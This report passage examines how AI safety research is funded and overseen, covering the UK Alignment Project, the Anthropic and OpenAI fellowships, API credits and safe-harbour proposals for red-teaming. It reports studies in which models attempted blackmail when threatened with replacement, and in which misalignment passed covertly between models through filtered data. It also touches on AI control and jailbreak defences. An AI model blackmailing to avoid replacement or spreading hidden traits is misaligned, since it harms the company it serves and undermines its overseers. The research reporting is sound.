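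Control over publication follows the same pattern. The institute told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the funding source and the type of project, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. Its own funding agreement is standard and non-negotiable, but other funders can issue different terms. A researcher could therefore enter a government competition and receive a contract that a company helped write. Requiring every donor to accept the same publication clause would easily prevent this.

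The Alignment Project offers grants to nonprofits and universities, but a for-profit company may get venture capital from private backers in exchange for shares. Those investors then have a financial interest in the results, and a start-up that sells safety tools has a reason not to publish a study showing that they don't work. The institute warned that venture-funded projects might face further limits on sharing commercial or sensitive information.

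Recipients own the intellectual property they create, but they give the project a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use and sublicense it. This is mostly good for safety research, because methods that prevent accidents should spread. The clarification document does not exclude donors from receiving a sublicence, so the companies might get free use of methods that public money helped to develop.

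### Who sets the agenda

The institute wrote the list of research priorities, and the fund's advisers are supposed to "guide the direction and research focus". The list has two main questions. One is how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, which researchers call AI control. The other is how to design systems that don't try to do dangerous things.

The AI Security Institute wrote in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a post for other alignment researchers, that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the field underrated. It also admitted that the most detailed sections of its list tended to be those its own teams and collaborators had worked on. Many of the alignment questions concern scalable oversight and "debate", in which two AI models argue for different answers and a person, or a weaker model, decides who is right. The hope is that the judge can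 recognize a flaw more easily when an opponent points it out than find it alone.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has the clearest influence on the Alignment Project's research agenda. Applicants could go beyond the institute's list, and its *Our priority research areas* refers them to other lists by two frontier developers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and by the nonprofit Redwood Research. This gives the companies fairly weak influence, since they publish those lists for anyone to use. The grants cover mathematics, economics, cognitive science and learning theory, a much broader range than a typical company's research plan.

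The AI Security Institute would have reasons to stay on good terms with developers even without the Alignment Project. It tests unreleased models, so it needs the cooperation of the companies that make them, and that need may matter more than a gift of £5.6 million. The institute advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants, and its staff include former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2026 its home page featured a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose parent company is not a donor to the fund.

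The British government also wants people to use AI. When it launched the fund, it argued that a lack of trust was a major barrier to adoption and that solving alignment would remove it. Research can increase trust by making AI safer, but a study might find that people are right to distrust a product. The department that houses the institute would then have to welcome a result inconvenient for an industry it is trying to attract.

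### Advisers with other ties

The fund has seven expert advisers, some of whom have ties to donors, developers or grantees. Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, the only position the official lists give for him. In July 2025, before OpenAI became a donor, Transformer also identified him as a member of OpenAI's board. If he was still on the board in February 2026, he was advising the fund while helping to govern its largest known donor.

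Another adviser, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. The official lists of advisers include his posts at the Université de Montréal and the research center Mila but not LawZero, although the institute names him as LawZero's founder in its grant announcement. Two other advisers have less concerning ties. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, whose list of research ideas the institute recommends.

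None of this shows that anyone acted improperly. The institute says the advisers guide the fund's direction, and does not say that they score applications. It has not suggested that Kolter helped arrange OpenAI's gift or that Bengio saw LawZero's proposal. Bengio is among the best-known researchers in AI, and a proposal from his organisation would have been competitive at any fund. It would also be hard to assemble a board of leading alignment experts with no links to the companies or to any likely applicant.

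Because such ties are so common, the rules for handling them are important, but the published rules give little detail. The AI Security Institute told applicants that it would "consider" conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. It didn't explain whether a person with a conflict must leave the discussion, whether the rule covers advisers as well as reviewers, or who checks. The application documents also don't name the members of the selection board. The institute may have strict internal procedures, as government grant-makers often do. Publishing them, along with a record of who stepped aside from which decision, would take little effort, inform the public, and protect Bengio and Kolter from suspicion.

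### What the grants pay for

In its Scientist AI project, LawZero is trying to build a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The system has two main parts. The first tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can separate fact from opinion. For example, if someone claims in a forum post that a drug is harmless, the model should learn that somebody made the claim, not that it is true. LawZero hopes this will also keep the model from picking up bad habits from the way people write.

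The second part splits reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should not try to bring anything about and so should have no reason to deceive. However, readable messages don't guarantee an accurate view of what happens inside a model, since two components trained together could learn to use ordinary words in ways that a human reader misses.

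Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, one of the four Canadian recipients, is working on a problem that is easier to state in numbers. Some failures are so rare that ordinary testing will probably never find them. Suppose a model passes *n* independent tests without a single failure. The highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

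(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million conversations would produce 300 failures, which is a serious problem if each one gives somebody instructions for a weapon. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Jiang plans to adapt statistical tools designed for rare events, which researchers seldom use to evaluate language models. Better estimates would let a regulator compare two models that both appear perfect in ordinary tests. The tools will still depend on assumptions about how observed failures relate to unobserved ones, and those assumptions may not hold when someone deliberately attacks a model.

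Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training to reduce its errors. Two training runs can reach equally low errors with different solutions, and it is hard to predict which one an optimiser will find. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative optimiser, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it on larger models and examine whether researchers can use this knowledge to steer training towards aligned solutions when simpler, misaligned ones are also available. Even if the method works, researchers will still need a separate way to recognise which solutions are aligned.

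Other grants fund economists. Dirk Bergemann of Yale University, Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their colleagues study the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what developers should let those systems remember. A developer can run the same test on a model many times without the model remembering earlier runs, whereas an employer can't make a worker forget an inspection. At Stanford, Benjamin Van Roy is developing a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi leads a study of what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

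These projects suggest that the fund has supported some of the variety of research that OpenAI said it wanted. Little of the work depends on access to a company's unreleased models, so the researchers have less reason to worry about losing a developer's favour. Most of it is also too abstract to embarrass any particular donor.

The institute's announcements describe what the teams plan to do, and it is too early to judge the results. The recommended project length was 6 to 24 months, so a team that began in March 2026 could finish between September 2026 and March 2028.

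### The second round did not open on schedule

In February 2026 both the institute and the government promised a second round of applications that summer. As of March, the project's website still listed the round as expected. By 13 August the institute had written on the website that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason and announced no new money or donors for a later round.

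If the first round used the whole £27 million, the explanation may be that the fund was empty. The institute may also have wanted to see results first, or its priorities may have changed. Public management did not give researchers steady funding, which company programmes also often fail to provide. A team that had spent the spring preparing an application was no better off than one waiting for a second round of OpenAI's Fast Grants.

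The institute has run two other grant schemes, but neither appears to use developers' money. AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 per project, and Systemic Safety Grants, which selected 20 projects on the wider effects of AI on society. The institute mentions no company backers for either. ARIA, the research agency that also supports the Alignment Project, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Transformer's report mentions no company contribution to that programme.

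## Fellowships paid for by developers

A developer's fellowship pays researchers a stipend for a few months, covers their computing costs, and pairs them with a mentor from the company's staff, who often supplies the research idea as well. Applicants don't need a research plan or an employer, whereas applicants to the Alignment Project needed a plan and, in most cases, an employer. Anthropic and OpenAI both run these fellowships for safety research. Anthropic's is older and much better documented.

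### How the Anthropic Fellows Program works

Anthropic introduced the programme as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. It argued that many engineers wanted to work on AI safety but didn't know how to move into the field. Anthropic also expected to benefit, because it had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year and had found that supporting newcomers sped up progress on its own safety priorities.

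Anthropic reports in its newest call, for a cohort starting in January 2027, that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. The terms have become more generous since then.

| Cohort | Length | Weekly stipend (US) | Research budget per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 6 months | $2,100 | About $10,000 a month |
| October 2025 | 2 months, with a possible 4 more | $2,100 | Amount not advertised |
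| May, July and September 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 | About $15,000 a month |
| January 2027 | 4 months | $4,615 in economics and policy | About $15,000 a month in safety |

The newest stipend figure comes from Anthropic's advertisement for its economics and policy track. It works out to about $240,000 a year, compared with $109,200 for the first fellows. Safety fellows may well get the new amount too, but the advertisement doesn't cover them.

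For the October 2025 cohort, Anthropic tested applicants with a 90-minute coding exercise and a 55-minute coding interview. Those who passed spent 15 minutes discussing research ideas with a team lead from Anthropic's Alignment Science group, and five hours on a research project at home. This process should be good at finding fast programmers, but 15 minutes is very little time to judge someone's own ideas about safety, though that matters less if the mentors will supply the ideas.

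By January 2026 Constellation, a Berkeley nonprofit that supports AI safety research, was managing the applications and interviews. Anthropic calls it a "recruiting partner". Recruiters normally leave the final choice to the client, but it isn't clear from the advertisements who chooses the fellows. Applicants don't need a doctorate or machine learning experience. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, so applicants need the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada, which excludes most of the world's researchers.

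A "third-party talent partner", not Anthropic, employed the first fellows in 2025 and gave them access to health insurance and a retirement plan. The 2026 advertisements don't name an employer. Fellows can work in shared offices in Berkeley or London, or remotely.

In the newest call, Anthropic explains that mentors "pitch" projects to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor, so fellows choose among options set by the company. Possible mentors have included Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until 2024. The subjects include scalable oversight, interpretability, AI welfare and "model organisms", which are models in which researchers deliberately create a flaw to study it.

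Some Anthropic Fellows do not work on safety. By June 2026 Anthropic had expanded the programme to five tracks. Two of them, on reinforcement learning and on the performance of machine learning systems, are at least partly about making models more capable. Constellation supports the fellows in safety and security, while Anthropic itself supports those on capabilities projects. All of them applied through the same portal, which Anthropic planned to split. The reinforcement learning and performance tracks were still open for January 2027, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice to engineering students. It is unclear whether the figure of 200 includes fellows from these two tracks.

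Anthropic also has STEM Fellows and Conceptual Reasoning Fellows, who are separate from its safety fellows. They spend four months on fixed-term contracts, normally at the company's headquarters, building tests and training material that help Claude reason better. This work is product development, so these fellowships don't count as support for outside safety research. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* gives their pay as $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months. A safety fellow on the 2026 stipend gets about $65,000 for the same length of time. Part of the difference reflects experience, since the STEM track requires a doctorate and professional work in the field.

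### What the fellows publish

At the launch, Anthropic wanted every fellow to finish with a safety paper as first or joint first author. In January 2026 it wrote that over 80% of fellows in its previous cohorts had produced papers. By June it attributed that figure to "one of our earlier cohorts", and in the newest call it reports that over 65% of all fellows have published work from their fellowship. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean a decline, because a fellow can write a paper months before publishing it, and the most recent fellows have had the least time to publish.

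If the 65% applies to 200 people, at least 130 fellows have published something, which is a good result for short projects by people who are often new to the field. Of the rest, some are probably still writing, and some surely had projects that failed. An outsider can't tell whether any of them had a finished result that Anthropic didn't like.

The advertisements neither give Anthropic the right to approve or block a paper nor promise fellows that they can publish without approval. Anthropic doesn't need a formal right to learn about the results early, because the fellow's mentor works there and sees them long before anyone else.

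Two projects from the programme give some idea of how fellows treat the donor's own products. In the first, on "agentic misalignment", fellows tested 16 frontier models in simulated companies. They let each model send emails on its own and see sensitive information, then either threatened to replace it or gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's. The experiment tested whether a model that normally behaves well would act against the company under these conditions.

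Anthropic reports that some models "across labs" behaved harmfully, including by attempting blackmail, which implies that Claude was among them. So fellows test the donor's models, and Anthropic publicises results that are bad for the whole industry, including its own products.

A study of models resorting to blackmail is only a moderately demanding test of independence, because a company loses few customers over a fault that its competitors' models share. The study also supports Anthropic's long-held argument that advanced AI is dangerous. A paper finding that Claude behaved much worse than its rivals, or that one of Anthropic's published safety claims was wrong, would be a stronger test.

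The second project, by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others, is about how one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this "subliminal learning", and the basic experiment has three steps:

1. Take a "teacher" model with a particular trait, such as a fondness for owls, and have it generate sequences of numbers.
2. Filter the sequences, to remove anything that might refer to the trait.
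3. Train a "student" model on what is left, and check whether it has picked up the trait.

The student model came to prefer owls too, although its training data contained only numbers. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data. The effect appeared only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. This suggests that the numbers contain a pattern that only a closely related model picks up, rather than a hidden message that any reader could decode.

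This finding is awkward for every developer that trains new models on the output of older ones, because a new model could inherit an older model's undetected flaw from data that look harmless to any human inspector. The finding isn't specific to Claude, but it concerns a commercially important practice, and other companies could use it to improve their own training at no cost.

Some of the fellows' work goes into Anthropic's products. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) after seeing only a few attacks. Anthropic describes it as a key component of its "ASL3" safeguards, the protections it uses for models above a certain level of danger. If that is accurate, this fellow probably did more for the safety of a widely used product than most grant recipients will. A company would ordinarily pay its own staff to do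 this kind of work.

### OpenAI's Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026, with terms close to Anthropic's. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and must produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*, the stipend is $3,850 a week, with about $15,000 a month in compute credits. Anthropic was offering the same amounts at the time. The fellowship lasts almost five months, a little longer than Anthropic's but much shorter than the year OpenAI offered graduate students in 2023.

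The two companies also share an intermediary, Constellation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that OpenAI's fellows can work at Constellation's offices in Berkeley. Applicants sent their questions to a Constellation address. OpenAI wrote that it would review the applications, which suggests that its own staff chose the fellows. It didn't say in the announcement who would employ them or whether it would see papers before publication.

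OpenAI's list of topics is somewhat broader, covering ethics and privacy as well as robustness and the oversight of AI agents. The company also invited social scientists to apply. It didn't describe a system in which mentors pitch projects, so its fellows may have more freedom to bring their own. The first cohort finishes on 5 February 2027, and there is little evidence of whether fellows used that freedom until they publish their work.

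OpenAI had a credibility problem when it launched the fellowship. The Next Web reports that the journalist Ronan Farrow drew attention to the timing of the launch. During an investigation of the company, an OpenAI representative had responded to a request to interview researchers on existential safety by asking, "What do you mean by existential safety?" OpenAI had also dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, two months before it announced the fellowship.

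The fellowship's temporary outside researchers would be a poor replacement for OpenAI's own safety staff, though a cynical reader could conclude that OpenAI was using them as one. Fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they can't examine an unreleased model or take part in the decision to release it. A fellowship can still add to an internal team's research.

Google DeepMind's researchers mentor fellows in at least one independent programme. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the other frontier developers pay for safety fellowships of their own.

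### What a cohort costs

Anthropic hasn't announced a total for its programme, but its published terms suggest a cost of roughly $125,000 per fellow. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the 2026 stipend at a little over $65,000 for four months, or about 17 weeks, and the research budget adds $60,000.

The size of a cohort requires some guesswork. Anthropic advertised places for March and October 2025 and for May, July and late September 2026. If those five cohorts had shared 200 fellows equally, each would have had 40, and the later ones were probably larger because the first was so small. With 50 fellows, the sum is:

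stipends: 50 × $3,850 × 17 weeks ≈ $3.3 million

research budget: 50 × $15,000 × 4 months = $3.0 million

**estimated cost of one cohort ≈ $6.3 million**

At the higher stipend of $4,615, the estimate rises to $6.9 million. The pilot, with 10 to 15 fellows, would have cost $1.1 million to $1.7 million on the terms offered at the time. Three cohorts of 50 a year, the number Anthropic advertised for 2026, would cost about $19 million.

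The true figure could be lower, because fellows may not use their whole research budget and those in Britain received £2,310 a week (roughly $3,100) in 2026. But the estimate leaves out benefits, office space, Constellation's fees and the time of the mentors, who are among the company's most expensive employees. Even if the estimate is too high by half, Anthropic probably spends more on fellows in a year than the AI Safety Fund awarded in its first two rounds combined. Some of that money may go to fellows who don't work on safety.

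An OpenAI fellow costs more because the programme is longer. Twenty-one weeks of stipend and five months of credits at list price come to about $156,000 per fellow. OpenAI did not give a cohort size in its announcement, so the total can only safely be estimated as a rate, about $1.6 million for every ten fellows.

### Is this outside research?

Fellows employed by a third party are formally outside researchers, but they work closely with the developer that funds them. Anthropic's staff have interviewed applicants, and they propose the projects and supervise the work week to week. A fellow's main professional relationship is therefore with the developer, whereas a university scientist with a grant from the AI Safety Fund can go months without speaking to anyone at a donor company.

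Many fellows also end up working for the donor. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined it to work full-time on safety. If all 200 fellows had finished, 35% would be 70 people. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that over 40% had received a job offer, and in June it gave a range of 25% to 50%. These figures are compatible, since some people decline offers and the share presumably varies between cohorts.

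Anthropic says openly that it looks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time job at the company, and it wrote in 2025 that outside collaborations had given its teams substantial evidence about whom to hire. Fellows in the October 2025 cohort started with only two months, which Anthropic could extend by four depending on how well the collaboration was going. A fellow who wants the extension or a job has good reason to pick the project her mentor likes best and to hesitate before writing a paper that makes the mentor's earlier work look bad.

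The hiring figures are weaker evidence of capture than they appear, because the field has few employers. Constellation reports that over 80% of the first cohort of its own fellowship, Astra, now work full-time on AI safety, at employers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A promising safety researcher has a fair chance of ending up at a developer, whoever paid for her training. Most of Anthropic's fellows don't join the company, which reports that it has helped many of them find safety work elsewhere.

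The best argument for the fellowships is that they provide mentorship that a cash grant can't buy. A newcomer with $125,000 could rent plenty of computing power, but she couldn't hire Anthropic's researchers to meet her every week, suggest projects, and tell her which of her ideas somebody has already tried. In one interpretability project, for example, two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, worked with two mentors on a method for tracing some of the internal steps by which a model arrives at its answer. With the open-source release, any researcher can apply the method to the supported models.

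The fellowships give access to people at the companies, but not to unreleased models. Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open models and public interfaces, which any outsider can use, and OpenAI rules out internal access completely. The fellowships therefore do a lot to train new researchers but rather little to open the companies to scrutiny. An evaluation of Claude by an Anthropic fellow can be honest and careful, but a sceptical reader will still want someone with no mentor at Anthropic to repeat it.

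Independent training programmes such as MATS also use mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS is an educational nonprofit that pays its fellows $5,000 a month and gives them $8,000 a month for compute. When philanthropists pay for a programme like this, a developer can still influence a fellow's work through the mentor, but it can't cut off the fellow's income.

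## Free model use and API credits for researchers

An Anthropic fellow has a research budget of about $15,000 a month. A researcher without a fellowship can ask Anthropic or OpenAI for free use of their models, but the usual limit is $1,000 in API credits per project. Researchers in these programmes can design their own studies, and no company mentor reviews their work. But the programmes are of little help to someone whose research involves attacking a model, because both companies can still suspend accounts that break their usage rules.

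### Who can get the credits

Anthropic has given selected safety researchers access to Claude since 2022, before the model was on sale, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. In May 2024, researchers still applied by emailing two or three sentences about their plans, and Anthropic told them to expect a reply within a few business days. It revised the programme that July.

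Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) sets out the current terms. The company reviews applications on the first Monday of each month and gives successful applicants $1,000 in credits, or more in rare cases. The research must be on safety or alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority. Anthropic can reject an application for any reason. It sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and doesn't reply to people it turns down.

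OpenAI's Researcher Access Program also offers up to $1,000 in credits, but it is slower. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* says that the company reviews proposals in March, June, September and December, and that credits arrive four to six weeks after the decision. Someone who applies in early April might not receive credits until late July. The credits expire after a year. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says that researchers can't take them to a new university, and that applicants need an affiliation with a research organisation or a nonprofit that does research. OpenAI particularly wants to help people with little money or institutional support.

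OpenAI's list of topics is broader than Anthropic's. It includes alignment, fairness and misuse, but also how to make AI models easier to use, which is closer to product research. On its application site, OpenAI also lists interpretability and robustness, and invites proposals on other questions. OpenAI reopened the programme in early 2025 after a pause and was still advertising it in August 2026, though it may not have stayed open since.

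The companies appear to choose the recipients. OpenAI checks that a proposal fits its priorities and that the applicant is genuine, and neither company mentions outside reviewers. That is reasonable for $1,000 grants, since paying reviewers could easily cost more than the grants they approved. But without outside reviewers, a company can turn down a critic without anyone else noticing.

There is less information about Google and Microsoft. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure and found that five disclose giving API credits to outside researchers: Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer. OpenAI is not among them, although it had a public application page. Microsoft declined to take part. It is unclear whether safety research is an explicit purpose of Google's credits, or whether Microsoft has a comparable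 scheme.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both been more generous to science in general than to safety research. Anthropic's AI for Science programme, launched with a particular focus on biology, offers up to $20,000 in credits per project, according to the University of British Columbia's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). That is 20 times the usual safety grant. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that OpenAI will give 100,000 researchers free access to its most advanced models through 2027. Some of these researchers may study safety, but the offer is meant to speed up science and mathematics, and a chat window is poorly suited to testing a model on thousands of questions.

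### What $1,000 buys

Companies charge for API use by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Text that the model reads is normally cheaper than text it writes. To see roughly which kinds of research $1,000 can pay for, suppose an advanced model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written.

A short question and answer of 500 tokens each would cost

500 × $5/1,000,000 + 500 × $25/1,000,000 = $0.015

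so $1,000 would buy about 66,700 of them. Harder tests cost much more. A model that reasons at length before answering may write 10,000 tokens for one question. An AI agent is more expensive still because it typically rereads its earlier work at every step. If it takes 50 steps and reads an average of 40,000 tokens each time, it reads two million tokens in a single task.

| Test | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost of one test | Tests for $1,000 |
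|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 500 | 500 | $0.015 | About 66,700 |
| Hard question with long reasoning | 1,000 | 10,000 | $0.255 | About 3,900 |
| Agent task with 50 steps | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | $12.50 | 80 |

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the AI Safety Fund supported, has 322 questions. Running a text-only test of that length ten times, to see how much the answers vary, would take 3,220 queries and cost about $820 with long reasoning. One grant would barely cover this for one model. Doing the same for five versions of the instructions, to compare them, would cost about $4,100.

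A $1,000 grant would not cover an agent evaluation. Running fifty tasks ten times each would cost $6,250, although discounts for rereading the same text could reduce this considerably. OpenAI doesn't add credits to existing grants but lets researchers apply again, so someone who won a grant in all four of a year's reviews would get $4,000. Studying rare failures would cost even more. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million conversations takes three million tests, which would cost $45,000 even with short questions.

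The credits are therefore most useful for a pilot study, or for a student who wants to test an idea before applying to a larger funder. Thinking Machines Lab's grants of up to $50,000 in credits suit a full experiment better, but they pay for work on open-weight models, so they can't replace access to Claude or ChatGPT.

### What the credits cost the company

Credits normally cost a company less than their list price. Suppose a company spends 40 cents on computing for every dollar of credits used, and a researcher uses $700 of a $1,000 grant before the rest expires. The grant has cost the company $280.

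The true cost also depends on what the researcher would have done without the grant. If she would have bought $300 of use with her own money, the company also loses the $180 profit on that sale, which brings the cost of the grant to $460. If the company is short of computing power and has to turn away paying customers, the cost approaches the list price. But the grant may also win the company a paying customer.

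Credits can save a researcher money she would have spent anyway, but if she needed only $200 of model use, the other $800 of a $1,000 credit is worth nothing to her. The fairest way to report credits is to give the list value of those that researchers used, separately from cash. The same applies to the larger credits for cyber defence and the cloud credits in the UK's Alignment Project.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's programme terms include neither a total nor a list of recipients, and there is no good evidence that any other developer publishes this information for its research credits. The transparency index gives companies little reason to publish it, because they score the point for researcher credits by disclosing how they grant them. The closest disclosures Wan and colleagues found were from Amazon and IBM, which give rounded numbers of users with specialised access.

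Any estimate depends heavily on the number of recipients. Anthropic's programme would be worth $120,000 a year at list price if it approved ten standard applications a month, and $12 million, about as much as the whole AI Safety Fund, if it approved 1,000. The company says it receives thousands of applications a month, so either figure is possible. Publishing a yearly count of approvals would settle the question without revealing anything about individual researchers.

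### What the credits leave out

API credits don't give researchers access to a model's weights, so they can't study its internal workings as the Oxford group did with DeepSeek's models. They normally can't see its training data either. Wan and colleagues gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI no points for disclosing the properties of their training data, and none of the 13 companies disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate their models. When a model answers correctly, researchers may therefore be unable to tell whether it solved the problem or remembered the answer.

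The credits also pay only for the versions that ordinary customers use. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for very few testing partners, and its programme doesn't cover fine-tuning, so a researcher can't use it to test how much extra training would remove Claude's safeguards. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that outsiders have trouble telling whether a refusal comes from the model itself, a separate filter or the surrounding software.

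They also note that researchers need a model that stays the same throughout a study. A company can update or withdraw a model at any time, which makes it hard for anyone else to repeat the experiment. Anthropic provides access to certain retired models in special cases, but at the standard price and outside the credit programme.

The most serious gap is in protection for red-teaming. OpenAI invites research on how people could misuse its models, but recipients must still obey its usage policies. If OpenAI suspends a researcher's account, she can appeal through its help centre. Anthropic also gives credit recipients no exemption from its usage policy, and it takes action when the share of an organisation's requests that break the rules passes a threshold. It recommends that a research programme with many members share one account, so a single red-teamer could cause all her colleagues to lose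 access, even those doing harmless work.

Anthropic offers two ways around this. Researchers who study jailbreaks can apply to its bug bounty programme, and researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to request an exemption. Exemptions are convenient for Anthropic because an employee can vouch for the researcher, but they give the most freedom to attack Claude to people who already have ties to the company.

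OpenAI's conditions on publishing are fairly light. Its *Sharing & publication policy* welcomes research on the API and doesn't require OpenAI's approval for papers, but it does ask researchers to report safety problems immediately. To protect its users, OpenAI may also take "appropriate actions" in response to publications on security or misuse, which could simply mean fixing the flaw. The policy is old, with suggested wording about GPT-3, a model from 2020. Researchers would be better off with a clear promise that they won't lose their accounts for publishing unwelcome results.

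### The safe harbour proposal of 2024

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed such a promise in March 2024. They examined seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Most of these companies prohibited red-teaming techniques in their terms of service, and researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued. None of the seven offered comprehensive protection, according to a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

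The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image generator company, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who was investigating whether its images copied existing work. Replacing suspended accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. The paper withholds details of most other cases to protect the researchers, so it is hard to judge how many suspensions were mistakes. The paper also says that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

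One of the proposal's two parts is a legal safe harbour, under which a company promises not to sue people for good-faith research. This includes claims under two US laws, one on unauthorised access to computers and the other on bypassing copyright protections. The company also waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. Only a government can rule out criminal charges, so researchers could still be prosecuted, for example for generating images that are illegal to generate for any reason.

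Under the technical safe harbour, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to suspend or otherwise penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers, sets up an independent review of access requests, and offers a transparent appeal after a suspension. It also promises not to restrict research because the results might be against its interests. For credit programmes, the technical safe harbour is more useful than the legal one, because a company can quickly end a project by closing an account, without going to court.

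In return, researchers must avoid violating users' privacy or damaging systems, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company should not be the only one to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, but in 2024 Anthropic and Meta both reserved that decision for themselves.

### What developers had adopted by 2026

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues found the limits of this protection unclear. In July 2024, OpenAI's bug bounty rules included a safe harbour for vulnerability research that followed its guidelines. Its separate policy on technical security flaws excludes jailbreaks and directs people who find them to other channels. One such channel may be the bounty reported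 in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

| Part of the proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No lawsuits over good-faith safety research | Partly adopted in 2024, with unclear limits | In 2024, for traditional security research only |
| No penalties for researchers' accounts | No general exemption | Exemptions for some close collaborators of staff |
| Independent review of access requests | None mentioned | None mentioned |
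| Appeal after a suspension | Through the help centre | None mentioned in the credit programme's terms |

The transparency index has an indicator for whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. Wan and colleagues gave IBM full marks in the category that includes this indicator, so IBM must have disclosed its policy. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero in the category, so they had not disclosed one. A company could score this point even if its policy gives researchers very little protection. It is unclear whether Google or Meta has widened its safe harbour since 2024.

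In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes for others, published a safe harbour framework for AI research in a new attempt to set a common standard (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers whom a third party sues. These commitments cover most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention restoring suspended accounts or an independent review of requests for access.

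HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the framework. It mentioned Anthropic in the announcement, but only as a customer. Adoption should be easy to check because, according to CyberScoop, participating companies can display a banner on their HackerOne profiles.

### Who should control access

A company can cut off model access in the middle of a study, whereas a researcher who has received a cash grant can usually keep working even if the donor regrets it. Losing access is a bigger problem than losing the credits. A researcher can look for other funding to replace $1,000 in credits, but if the company closes her account, she can't test its models even with somebody else's money.

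This can affect research even when no one is suspended. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers choose milder attacks, or test text when images would be more revealing, because they worry about how companies will react. Others share their findings only with a few close contacts. The evidence comes from informal conversations Longpre and colleagues had with each other and with other colleagues, which they acknowledge is an imperfect sample. It leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, so it could understate the problem.

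The companies have good reasons to keep some control. A researcher who asks a model for instructions to make a weapon sends much the same text as a criminal would. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to avoid suspension, criminals would do it too, and they might also steal real researchers' accounts. A company that receives thousands of applications each month can't thoroughly investigate everyone who applies for $1,000 in credits.

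The 2024 proposal has two answers to this. The first is to judge researchers by their conduct afterwards, so that anyone who broke the rules loses the protection. That works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine what happened. It works less well for account suspensions on the most dangerous subjects, because a model may already have given the wrong person a recipe for a pathogen by the time anyone investigates. The second is to let trusted universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, which would take over some of the companies' work and stop them from deciding alone which of their critics are legitimate.

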